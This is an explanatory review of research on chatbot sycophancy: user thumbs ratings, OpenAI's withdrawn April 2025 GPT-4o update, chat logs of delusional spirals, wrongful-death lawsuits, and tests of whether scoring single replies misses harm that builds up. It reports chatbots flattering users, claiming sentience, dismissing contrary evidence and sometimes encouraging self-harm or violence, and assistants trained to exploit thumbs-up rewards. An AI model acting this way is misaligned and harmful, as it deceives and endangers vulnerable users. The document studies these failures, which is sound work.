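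Some flagged conversations look more like a service than a loss of control. In one group with moderate potential for outsourced actions, people asked for complete news articles to publish on social media. They got what they wanted and had good reason to be satisfied, whatever readers might think of the articles.

The grading rules may also have selected for satisfied users. For distorted beliefs, Opus was instructed to give a lower grade if the user pushed back. Suppose a hundred people receive the same overconfident reply. Eighty accept it, and 90% of them give a thumbs-up, while twenty object and only 40% of them do. Overall approval is 80%. If Opus flags only the conversations of those who accepted, approval among flagged conversations will be 90%. Some of the extra approval could therefore arise because satisfied users argue less, rather than because users prefer risky replies.

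Timing probably explains less of the difference in approval. Flagged conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025, while thumbs-ups rose from 73% of ratings in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. Sharma and colleagues describe a check for topic but not for month. If flagged conversations were twice as common from June 2025 as before, their later dates alone would raise their approval by just under one percentage point.

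The researchers point out two other limits. They had no ratings of alternative replies, so they can't tell whether Hannah would have liked a guarded answer just as much. They also matched each rating to the whole conversation up to that point. If Hannah tapped the thumbs-up at turn 60 because the assistant had helped her find a flat, her tap would count as approval of a conversation that included turn 40.

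Few users rate replies, and Anthropic expects those who do to over-represent conversations that went notably well or badly. Tapping thumbs up or thumbs down also shares the full conversation with the company, which could discourage people from rating when they have just described a break-up or an abusive parent. The ratings may therefore be least complete for the conversations where users and detached raters have the most to disagree about.

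Users may also approve because they want to hand over some decisions. Anthropic stresses that they actively asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and usually accepted the answer, rather than being passively manipulated. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone can be reasonable, and that high approval could reflect a lasting human wish to do so. They consider deference disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that aren't the person's own.

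Users may experience handing over a task as a gain in control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an in-depth study of 51 daily chatbot users, which concluded that the agency people felt they gained shaped how they used AI. Someone who freezes whenever she has to write to her former partner may feel more capable once an assistant has written the message. An outsider reading the transcript would see only that she didn't write it. Researchers would have to ask her whether she felt more capable, ideally after her former partner had replied.

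Training directly on thumbs data is still risky, because a reward model that learned to predict these thumbs-ups would probably learn to favour some of the features Opus flagged, whatever caused the association. The effect could be weaker in a system that also uses other labels, since a reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested separately neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged risky replies.

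### What users say in public

People who discuss assistants online often give the reasons that a thumbs-up leaves out. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The discussions date from July to December 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

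About 10.0% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.5% expressed negative ones. These figures don't show that users were evenly divided, because the researchers estimated them by counting words from lists. A complaint such as "stop telling me my ideas are brilliant" could count as positive because of "brilliant". Their 73 search terms also included words as general as "letter" and "conversation". The individual accounts are more informative than the totals, though they come from people who chose to post, on a site whose users tend to be young, Western and comfortable with technology.

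Users who valued ChatGPT's affirmation were often coping with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse, manage a mental health crisis or calm down during an autistic meltdown, and a few credited it with saving their lives. A mental health practitioner praised GPT-4o for acknowledging how much courage it took to seek help. In Chi and colleagues' terms, this acknowledgement is closer to soothing than to endorsement. People defending "sycophancy" may therefore be defending a kind of reply that many clinicians would also approve of.

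But people sometimes need endorsement to recognise abuse. If Hannah's former partner really was controlling her, comfort alone might not have helped her see it. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should vary an assistant's agreeableness with the situation instead of trying to eliminate affirmation everywhere. That would be difficult in a case like Hannah's, because the right amount depends on facts the assistant can't check.

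Other users described harm they had felt as it happened. One user with health anxiety said that ChatGPT kept their worrying going by supplying figures about illnesses whenever asked, and then offered more. This person was as immersed as other users but still recognised that getting what they asked for was making them worse.

Another user had become convinced by ChatGPT's praise that a project would succeed. When people began to say that the assistant was designed to please, the user lost confidence, abandoned the project and no longer knew what to believe. In the Claude data, people who had taken on false beliefs mostly still held them and still gave high ratings. This account suggests that people can come to regret a belief later, outside the conversation, where no thumbs button would record it. It also shows that discovering the flattery can itself do harm, since the abandoned project may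 have had some merit.

Several users had found ways to test for sycophancy, most of which involved stepping outside their own position. They proposed business ideas they knew were bad, put the same question to another chatbot, or removed any hint of the answer they wanted. One pretended to be a different person. Hannah could similarly open a new conversation and describe the break-up as her former partner might. If the assistant sided with him too, she would learn that its agreement depended on who was asking, but she still wouldn't know whether he had manipulated her.

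## Case reports of a withdrawn update and of harmful long conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update. It had launched the update because users' ratings favoured the new version, although some expert testers had doubts about it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

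The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores "You're right, he was manipulating you" 0.3 below a guarded reply, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. Under the training rule described earlier, with β = 0.1, an assistant that used to validate Hannah half the time would do so about 5% of the time if only the primary signal counted. With the same scores, it would validate her 20% of the time if thumbs made up a fifth of the total reward, and 73% if they made up half.

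In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings, and that this model was probably too easy to exploit. He argues that when training uses several rewards, the assistant improves on whichever is easiest to raise. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the reply. This is always true of thumbs ratings, since users rate replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues later made a similar conjecture. But OpenAI's account is an early assessment that doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, and the company also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

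### What each check found before the launch

| Check | Who or what did the judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tests for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | A small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing | OpenAI's own experts, talking with the model | Some felt that it was slightly "off" |

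None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good results, and it launched because the users who had tried the update liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

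The testers, like the data workers who used Anthropic's early interface, took part in the conversations as a job, so they were neither ordinary detached raters nor immersed users. The offline evaluations were even more detached but missed the problem, so detachment alone was not enough to reveal it. The testers knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. They could also explore more freely than an annotator who compares two replies to one message.

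The A/B test had a more basic weakness. It relied partly on thumbs ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them, so the update was likely to do well on that measure whether or not it served users better.

The testers' unease turned out to be justified, but this case doesn't show how far a developer should trust such impressions in general. Lambert notes that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down. To judge how reliable the testers' unease was as a warning, one would also have to count the times they felt uneasy about an update that then caused no trouble.

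The users in the A/B test may have been right about their own conversations. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet could have had good reason to approve, and an average over all users would have hidden the poor advice to people like Hannah.

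Other users helped to expose the fault. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend, and Lambert describes a huge public backlash. People can evidently recognise sycophancy directed at them, at least when it is this blatant. Unlike a thumbs-down on one reply, a written complaint can also describe a pattern across many replies.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good, add evaluations for sycophancy, and give hands-on testing more influence, and said it might let volunteers try some versions early. Measuring long-term satisfaction would bring ratings closer to users' later judgements, though it would still miss errors that users never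 discover.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

The withdrawn version was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain most cases in which people came to harm over months of conversation. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 such cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The users, or in some cases their families, had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Some answered a public survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

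The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o 81% of the time and GPT-5 12% of the time.

Several of the conversations began with ordinary uses. One user was writing a screenplay, grew attached to a character the chatbot played, and developed romantic feelings after it wrote love letters. Another came to believe they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, while the chatbot compared them to geniuses. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, and about half involved claims that the AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide.

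The team drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fit every message, with the three preceding messages as context.

| Content of the message | Share of that party's messages |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% |
| Chatbot reflects back what the user said | 36.3% |
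| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% |
| Chatbot says that others admire the user | 3.6% |

Three researchers judged each of 560 items to check the coding. Their agreement with one another was 0.61 and Gemini's agreement with the majority was 0.57, both corrected for chance. In the half of the items that the team drew at random, Gemini found a match in 49 and the human majority in 25. The percentages in the table may therefore be much too high, although the error varies between codes.

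Moore and colleagues also found at least one sign of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages. But they counted reflective summaries, a standard technique in counselling, as sycophancy. "It sounds as if the lie hurt more than the silences" could have counted, whether or not it was good for Hannah to hear.

Messages expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, were followed by more than twice as much conversation as other messages. Claims of sentience by the chatbot also went with longer conversations. The analysis compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations. A message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages after it, while one halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100. The result for romantic messages therefore mainly shows that they occur in conversations that are longer overall. Romance may prolong a conversation,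 long conversations may become romantic, or loneliness may lead to both.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Two researchers confirmed by hand that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in 66% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. In about 10%, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Users expressed thoughts of violence in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 17% of those cases. The paper gives both 17% and 33% as the share in which the chatbots encouraged violence.

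Some users did express doubts during the conversation. One of the 19 showed the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted its claims about AI sentience, but the chatbot dismissed them. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of users who asked for sanity checks or admitted they were increasingly stressed, while the assistant continued as before. Families in these reports typically describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, and rarely a single catastrophic reply.

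Moore and colleagues did not collect ratings, so their study can't show whether these users would have given a thumbs-up at the time. They selected people who later judged, or whose families judged, that they had come to harm. Someone can make that judgement and still feel affection for the chatbot. One participant told the chatbot that it might have lied without knowing it, and that a true friend wouldn't leave after one fight.

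Even with very little context, Gemini, acting as a detached rater, could recognise when an assistant claimed to be conscious or endorsed an impossible theory. Many of the problems were therefore visible in single replies, at least once a conversation had gone badly wrong. But an annotator who saw only an early page of the screenplay would have found nothing to object to.

The logs can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur, because of how the researchers found the participants. A broad sample like Anthropic's is better evidence for that. The logs also mostly involve older models. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behaviours such as flattery, expressing emotions and offering to replace human relationships. The tests used opening messages that had led older models to behave in these ways, or rewritten versions of them. The lowest violation rate fell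 from 27% for a model released in April 2026 to 14% for Grok-4.7, released in September. Even Grok-4.7 failed to disclose that it was an AI in 53% of the checks for that behaviour.

### Whether the chatbot only echoed the user

People have built delusions around radio and television without those technologies necessarily causing them. A chatbot might similarly repeat a user's delusions without making them worse. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from 19 people and almost the same number of messages. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then modelled how each message changed the odds that later ones would do so. In the model, these effects add up, and each effect fades with every further turn by the user or chatbot it influences.

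| Influence | Strength (log-odds) | Share left after one further turn | Average accumulated effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 22% | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 42% | 1.5 times |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 75% | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 76% | 3.0 times |

A user's delusional message affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. The statistical model fitted the logs significantly worse without the chatbot's influence on the user.

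If the same holds in less extreme conversations, the reply at turn 40 matters partly because the assistant rereads it before each later reply. Hannah might begin to wonder at turn 50 whether she had been unfair to the man, but the assistant might still repeat its verdict to stay consistent. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, which can't be done by comparing two opening replies.

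These results fit the idea that users and chatbots amplify each other's delusions, but they don't prove it. One party's statements help to predict the other's, but a third factor, such as a worsening illness or a change of topic, could influence both. The labelling may also have exaggerated short-term effects. The language model that labelled each message also saw the three before it, so an earlier delusional message could have made it more likely to label the next one delusional. An experiment that tried to deepen people's delusions would give stronger evidence, but it would be unethical.

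### Long conversations and the lawsuits

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. An annotator who rated only the first reply would rightly approve of it. OpenAI said it was strengthening the safeguards but gave no figures for how often this happens.

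On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued the company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the complaint, Raine first used ChatGPT for homework, later confided in it, and eventually turned to it about suicide.

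OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

A hundred appropriate replies don't show that the others were harmless, and in OpenAI's own example, a conversation has good replies before a bad one. Earlier risk factors don't rule out harm from a bad reply, because the people who have them may be the most affected by one. But a few alarming excerpts wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused the death, because they leave out the rest of the conversation and what else was happening in his life. OpenAI submitted transcripts to the court under seal, and in December OpenAI (2025) reported that the family had chosen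 to keep only part of them sealed.

Another case involves harm to someone outside the conversation. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges in a federal lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Her estate is suing separately in a California state court. On 13 April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt his estate's case in favour of the state one (Daily Journal, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT was responsible.

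If the allegation is true, the user's ratings could not have been relied on to reflect the harm, because the person most at risk never saw the replies. Hannah's former partner is in a similar position, though the stakes are much lower. If the assistant is wrong about him, he bears some of the harm but cannot rate the reply.

MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge granted a petition in February 2026 to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI. By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The court approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August. None of these steps decided whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's death or illness. The number of lawsuits is also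 a poor measure of how common such harm is, because it depends on who finds a lawyer.

In October, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. Lambert, writing about the April 2025 update, blamed an error in training and evaluation, and said that the people who train assistants' behaviour at the leading companies weren't thinking about user retention. Thumbs ratings could have made an assistant more agreeable under either explanation.

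Anyone who reads these transcripts now, including a juror, knows how the conversations ended. That knowledge can make an early reply look more obviously dangerous than it would have looked to an annotator at the time. To find out how much of the danger was visible in advance, researchers could cut the transcripts off well before the harm occurred, mix them with equally long and emotional conversations that ended well, and ask readers which ones ended in harm.

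## Tests of whether scoring each reply misses harm that builds up

The case against single-reply ratings combines three claims: assistants behave worse as a conversation goes on, scoring replies one at a time misses the harm, and training on those scores causes it. Each could be true without the others. The assistant might side with Hannah more strongly at turn 40 than at turn 2, yet an annotator who read only turns 39 and 40 might still spot the problem. Or it might answer her in the same mild way all evening, so that no single reply looks bad and the harm comes from all twenty together. Either pattern could also come from something other than ratings, such as the text the model first learned from.

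### A reward model choosing among 32 replies

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model given the conversation as input gives risky replies lower scores. The reward model was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had been trained to encourage helpful, honest and harmless replies.

To find conversations in which an assistant might go wrong, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidates, each ending with a message that invited a risky reply, such as a request to confirm a claim or decide what the user should do. A smaller model, instructed to behave badly, answered each one ten times, and the researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often led to disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus labelled every reply. If a user had asked the assistant to make a moral decision for them, a direct answer counted as disempowering, but a reply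 that pointed them back to their own values did not.

The test used best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model scores N replies to the same message and the researchers keep only the highest-scoring one. With N = 1 the reward model has no influence, and its influence grows with N. If 30% of the possible replies to Hannah were disempowering, a reward model that always avoided such replies would almost never pick one at N = 32, because the 32 would nearly always include a safe reply. A reward model that always favoured disempowering replies would pick one nearly every time, while a model with no preference would do so about 30% of the time.

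Sharma and colleagues calculated both extremes for comparison. The real reward model behaved much like the scorer with no leaning, and neither raised nor substantially lowered the rate of disempowering replies. This is better than users' thumbs-ups on risky conversations would suggest, but training with this reward model would probably do little to correct an assistant that already gave such replies.

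An average near zero can hide errors in both directions, with the reward model penalising some risky replies and favouring others. The labels were also noisy: Opus sometimes labelled two replies differently for no apparent reason, or because one added a phrase like "but you know best" to identical advice. Random labelling errors would make any reward model look more neutral than it is. The conversations were artificial, and the researchers chose them for being difficult.

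The test also covers only harm that Opus could recognise in the final reply. If Hannah's twentieth reply looked harmless and the damage came from its resemblance to the previous nineteen, Opus might not have labelled it as disempowering, and the test would then not have detected the reward model's failure to penalise it.

### How much people's choices reward agreement

A reward model learns its biases from preference data. In 2023, a team led by Mrinank Sharma, who also led the study of Claude conversations, reported that sycophancy was common in five assistants. Researchers have since cited that work to support the view that human feedback rewards agreement.

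In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked this in three datasets of human preferences. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply supported or challenged it. On 299 test examples, the model agreed with the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The table compares the replies people chose with those they rejected.

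| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate, as when a user has stated a fact correctly. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. But training can amplify even a small majority, so a weak preference may still be harmful.

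The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one in Chatbot Arena (by 23.4 percentage points of comparisons) and HH-RLHF (by 3.4 points), but less often in Community Alignment (by 2.3 points). Hannah's claim about her former partner would probably count as contested or unverifiable. For contested claims of this kind, people chose the more agreeable reply more often in all three datasets, by 19.6, 14.7 and 3.3 points respectively.

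Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are the closest to immersed users, because they normally judge answers to their own prompts. Their preference for agreement roughly doubled from low-stakes to high-stakes claims (7.8 to 16.3 points), while among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who write their own prompts reward endorsement more. But the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and pairs of replies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a stake.

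### Failures after the first reply

Other researchers have used language models to judge when in a conversation assistants go wrong. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages, adapting them to the assistant's replies. In 390 of them, the user presses for unwarranted agreement or praise, or otherwise tests whether the assistant follows the evidence. The other 110 test whether the assistant acknowledges what the user has shared without distorting it or taking over the user's decisions.

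A judge model read each full transcript, scored it, and quoted the sentence that most clearly showed any failure. Under an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), eight recent assistants each failed between 26% and 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. They did worst on scenarios about family and friends and best on those about science and technology, where they could more easily check the facts.

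Of the sycophancy failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. Four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread of failures would put 80% there, and only the remaining 14 points need an explanation. The table shows where in the conversation the quoted sentences fell.

| Kind of failure | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, for comparison | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
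| All sycophancy, ordinary prompt | 6% | 17% | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| Giving way to pressure | 2% | 15% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Initial judgement that favours the user | 17% | 18% | 16% | 21% | 28% |

Much of the pattern arises because an assistant can't give way to pressure before the user has applied any. An initial judgement that favours the user needs no pressure, and the share of those failures that came in the first reply was close to what an even spread would give. The quotes also mark the clearest failure, not the earliest, so some problems began sooner than the table shows.

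Of the most severe failures, 99% came after the first reply, but that figure is partly a result of the scoring rules. The judge could give the top severity score when a failure recurred after the user pushed back, which can't happen in a first reply.

Even after these allowances, *FIGS* is good evidence that assistants become more sycophantic as pressure increases. It is much weaker evidence that scoring replies one at a time would miss the problem, because in nearly every failed conversation the judge could point to a particular sentence. An annotator who read that reply, with the conversation before it, might well have objected too. A test that stopped at the first reply, or a dataset of single-turn pairs, would miss these failures.

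Individual transcripts are unreliable guides. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran the same sycophancy scenarios three times, only 49% to 62% of the scenarios got the same verdict all three times, although the overall failure rates barely changed.

### Less sycophancy, more coldness

Pulipaka and colleagues also used a "factual" prompt to instruct the assistants to put accuracy first and keep a neutral tone. Sycophancy fell in all eight, such as from 64.4% to 7.4% of scenarios for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6-Astra. But the assistants more often ignored or distorted what users had said about their own feelings. Gemini's failure rate on those scenarios rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and GPT-6-Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. If Hannah had said that she felt stupid for trusting the man, an assistant given this prompt might have noted correctly that one lie doesn't prove manipulation and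 said nothing about how she felt.

Coldness also showed up earlier than sycophancy. Under the factual prompt, 38% of the quoted coldness failures were in the first reply, compared with 6% of the sycophancy failures. I estimate roughly that a developer who tested only Gemini's first replies would have seen the factual prompt cut sycophancy from about 4% to under 1% and raise coldness from about 2% to 16%. The developer might have rejected the prompt for its coldness without seeing most of the sycophancy it prevented. Testing only first replies can therefore give the wrong balance between two faults, as well as the wrong rate for each.

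Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a further prompt calling for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. It cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four assistants tested, without increasing coldness. They wrote it with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere, but the result suggests that an assistant can comfort Hannah and still be careful about the man.

### Later turns in real conversations

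The messages in *FIGS* came from a simulated user with a plan. Huang and colleagues, whose *Eudaimonia* tests of opening messages were described earlier, also used later messages from real people. They searched a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and found 229, each two to five exchanges long, in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one broke a rule, for example by flattering the user or claiming to have emotions. Sixteen models then each wrote a reply at every turn, with ChatGPT's original replies kept in the earlier turns.

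Most models did worse on whole conversations than on opening messages. Grok-4.7, the best of them, failed 20.1% of the checks, compared with 13.8% on opening messages. Each check paired a conversation with one rule, and a model failed if any of its replies broke that rule. Here too, arithmetic may explain the increase, because the conversations averaged 2.4 replies. If Grok had a 13.8% chance of breaking a rule in each reply, independently of the others, it would have failed about 30% of the checks. Its later replies may therefore have been no worse than its opening ones.

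Assuming independence overestimates how many conversations contain a violation, because violations tend to recur in the same conversations. Huang and colleagues showed this in a separate experiment with three older models, in which a simulated user continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges. When the first reply was acceptable, the models broke the rule in 25.6% of second replies and 31.5% of fourth replies. If violations at those rates were independent, over 60% of these conversations would have had at least one, but only 45.9% did.

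That experiment is also better evidence on whether replies get worse. The initial rise in the violation rate, from zero to 25.6%, shows little because the researchers had selected cases in which the first reply followed the rule. The later rise of about six points may be real deterioration. Where the first reply had broken the rule, the violation rate stayed between 67% and 69% throughout.

Scores for opening replies still predicted fairly well which models would do well later (rank correlation 0.73). But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth on opening replies to 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often there.

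*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) compared single messages with 20-turn conversations. It tested three small open models before and after steering them towards harmful habits, such as validating emotions without offering guidance. A judge scored the replies to people, many of them in a mental health crisis. The table gives average scores on a scale where 5 is best.

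| Model | Ordinary, single message | Ordinary, 20 turns | Most harmful version, single message | Most harmful version, 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 4.5 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The ordinary models did about equally well on single messages and in 20-turn conversations. The harmful versions did clearly worse over 20 turns, though some of their replies also became incoherent. Single messages were enough to tell a harmful version from an ordinary one, but they understated how bad it was.

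The ordinary models' steady scores are less reassuring than they look, because the user's messages never responded to the assistant's replies. Each "turn" was one sentence from a single post, and the next sentence arrived regardless of what the assistant had said. The replies therefore couldn't make the user more certain, so the test left out how Hannah might talk herself, with the assistant's help, into sending an accusation.

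### When exchange scores track the whole conversation

The best evidence that single-exchange scores capture most harm comes from Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They simulated users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression, psychosis or insecure attachment, and one of six aims, such as seeking validation or permission to do something risky. These users held 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine chatbots. One language model scored each exchange for risk, and another scored each conversation as a whole.

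A conversation's average exchange score correlated at 0.87 with its overall score. If harm usually came from combining replies that looked fine separately, the correlation should have been much lower. On 488 exchanges, clinicians' ratings correlated slightly better with the judge's (0.49) than with one another's (0.41), which gives the scores some clinical support.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to think that scoring replies in isolation can detect a lot. The researchers simulated crises based on 18 reported cases of harm and had a language model classify about 140,000 replies without the conversation history. The model classified 37% of them as making harm more likely. But it was given the scenario, which was based on a case that ended badly, and the researchers didn't compare its classifications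 with those of a rater who had read the history. Some of the 37% could be false alarms, and the figure doesn't measure how many harmful replies the model missed.

Even with a correlation of 0.87, exchange scores could also miss the worst conversations if those are rare. Suppose 100 conversations are scored from 1 to 10. In 60 of them, every exchange scores 1, as does the conversation as a whole. In another 37, all of these scores are 7. In the last three, every exchange scores only 2, but the whole conversation scores 10 because a user like Hannah has gradually handed over every decision. The correlation between the exchange averages and the whole-conversation scores is still about 0.90. A developer who relied on the averages would rank the three worst conversations just above the harmless ones and below all 37 of the moderately bad ones.

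Conversations that escalate suddenly can produce the same correlation. If nine exchanges score 1 and the tenth scores 10, the average is only 1.9. The developer could find this problem by looking at the highest score instead of the average, but that wouldn't help with a conversation made up entirely of 2s.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that some conversations stayed at low risk, some escalated gradually, some escalated early and remained bad, and some recovered. A single correlation can't show whether exchange scores miss rare cases. That would require knowing how many conversations had a high overall score but no high-scoring exchange. The correlation may also have been higher because both judges were Claude models, which may share blind spots, and because the conversations were short. One terrible exchange raises the average by up to 0.9 points in a conversation of ten exchanges, but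 by less than 0.1 in a conversation of a hundred.

Average risk rose during the conversations, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The test design accounts for some of that rise, because the simulated user tried to provoke a failure and could end the conversation once it succeeded.

A second experiment found that a bad reply makes further bad replies more likely, a harm that its own score leaves out. The researchers took the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more, replaced it with a calmer one, and let both versions continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer in the altered version, and the difference lasted through the five further exchanges they followed. A judge can therefore recognise a bad reply at turn 40 and still underestimate its harm.

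So the audit is evidence against the idea that most conversational harm is invisible in single exchanges, at least when the conversation lasts ten exchanges and the judge knows what to look for. It doesn't settle whether scoring single exchanges misses a small number of serious cases. It also doesn't test for slower harm, such as the kind that could build up when Hannah asks the same question every evening for a month.

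### Whether training on single-reply scores is the cause

None of the timing results explains why assistants behave as they do late in a conversation. *FIGS* measured finished assistants and didn't vary their training. Without retraining, its prompts changed how often the assistants were sycophantic by as much as 57 percentage points, but hardly changed when in the conversation the failures appeared.

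Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that personal material in the context can by itself increase agreement. They gave 14 models the same messages preceded by different material. A profile that matched the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier personal conversation also raised it, even when the conversation was somebody else's, whereas a long impersonal analysis slightly lowered it. Thirty-eight turns about a break-up might therefore make an assistant more agreeable than thirty-eight turns about a spreadsheet. Training could have taught the models this response, but they could also have learned it from ordinary human writing, in which people tend to be gentler with someone whose troubles they know.

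In one experiment, the same researchers trained a small Llama model with scores from an automated judge whose instructions either emphasised a value such as supportiveness or empathy, or played it down. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values had produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. The scores a model trains on can therefore make it more sycophantic. But the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. They also measured agreement in single replies, so the experiment doesn't show that such training makes an assistant deteriorate over a conversation.

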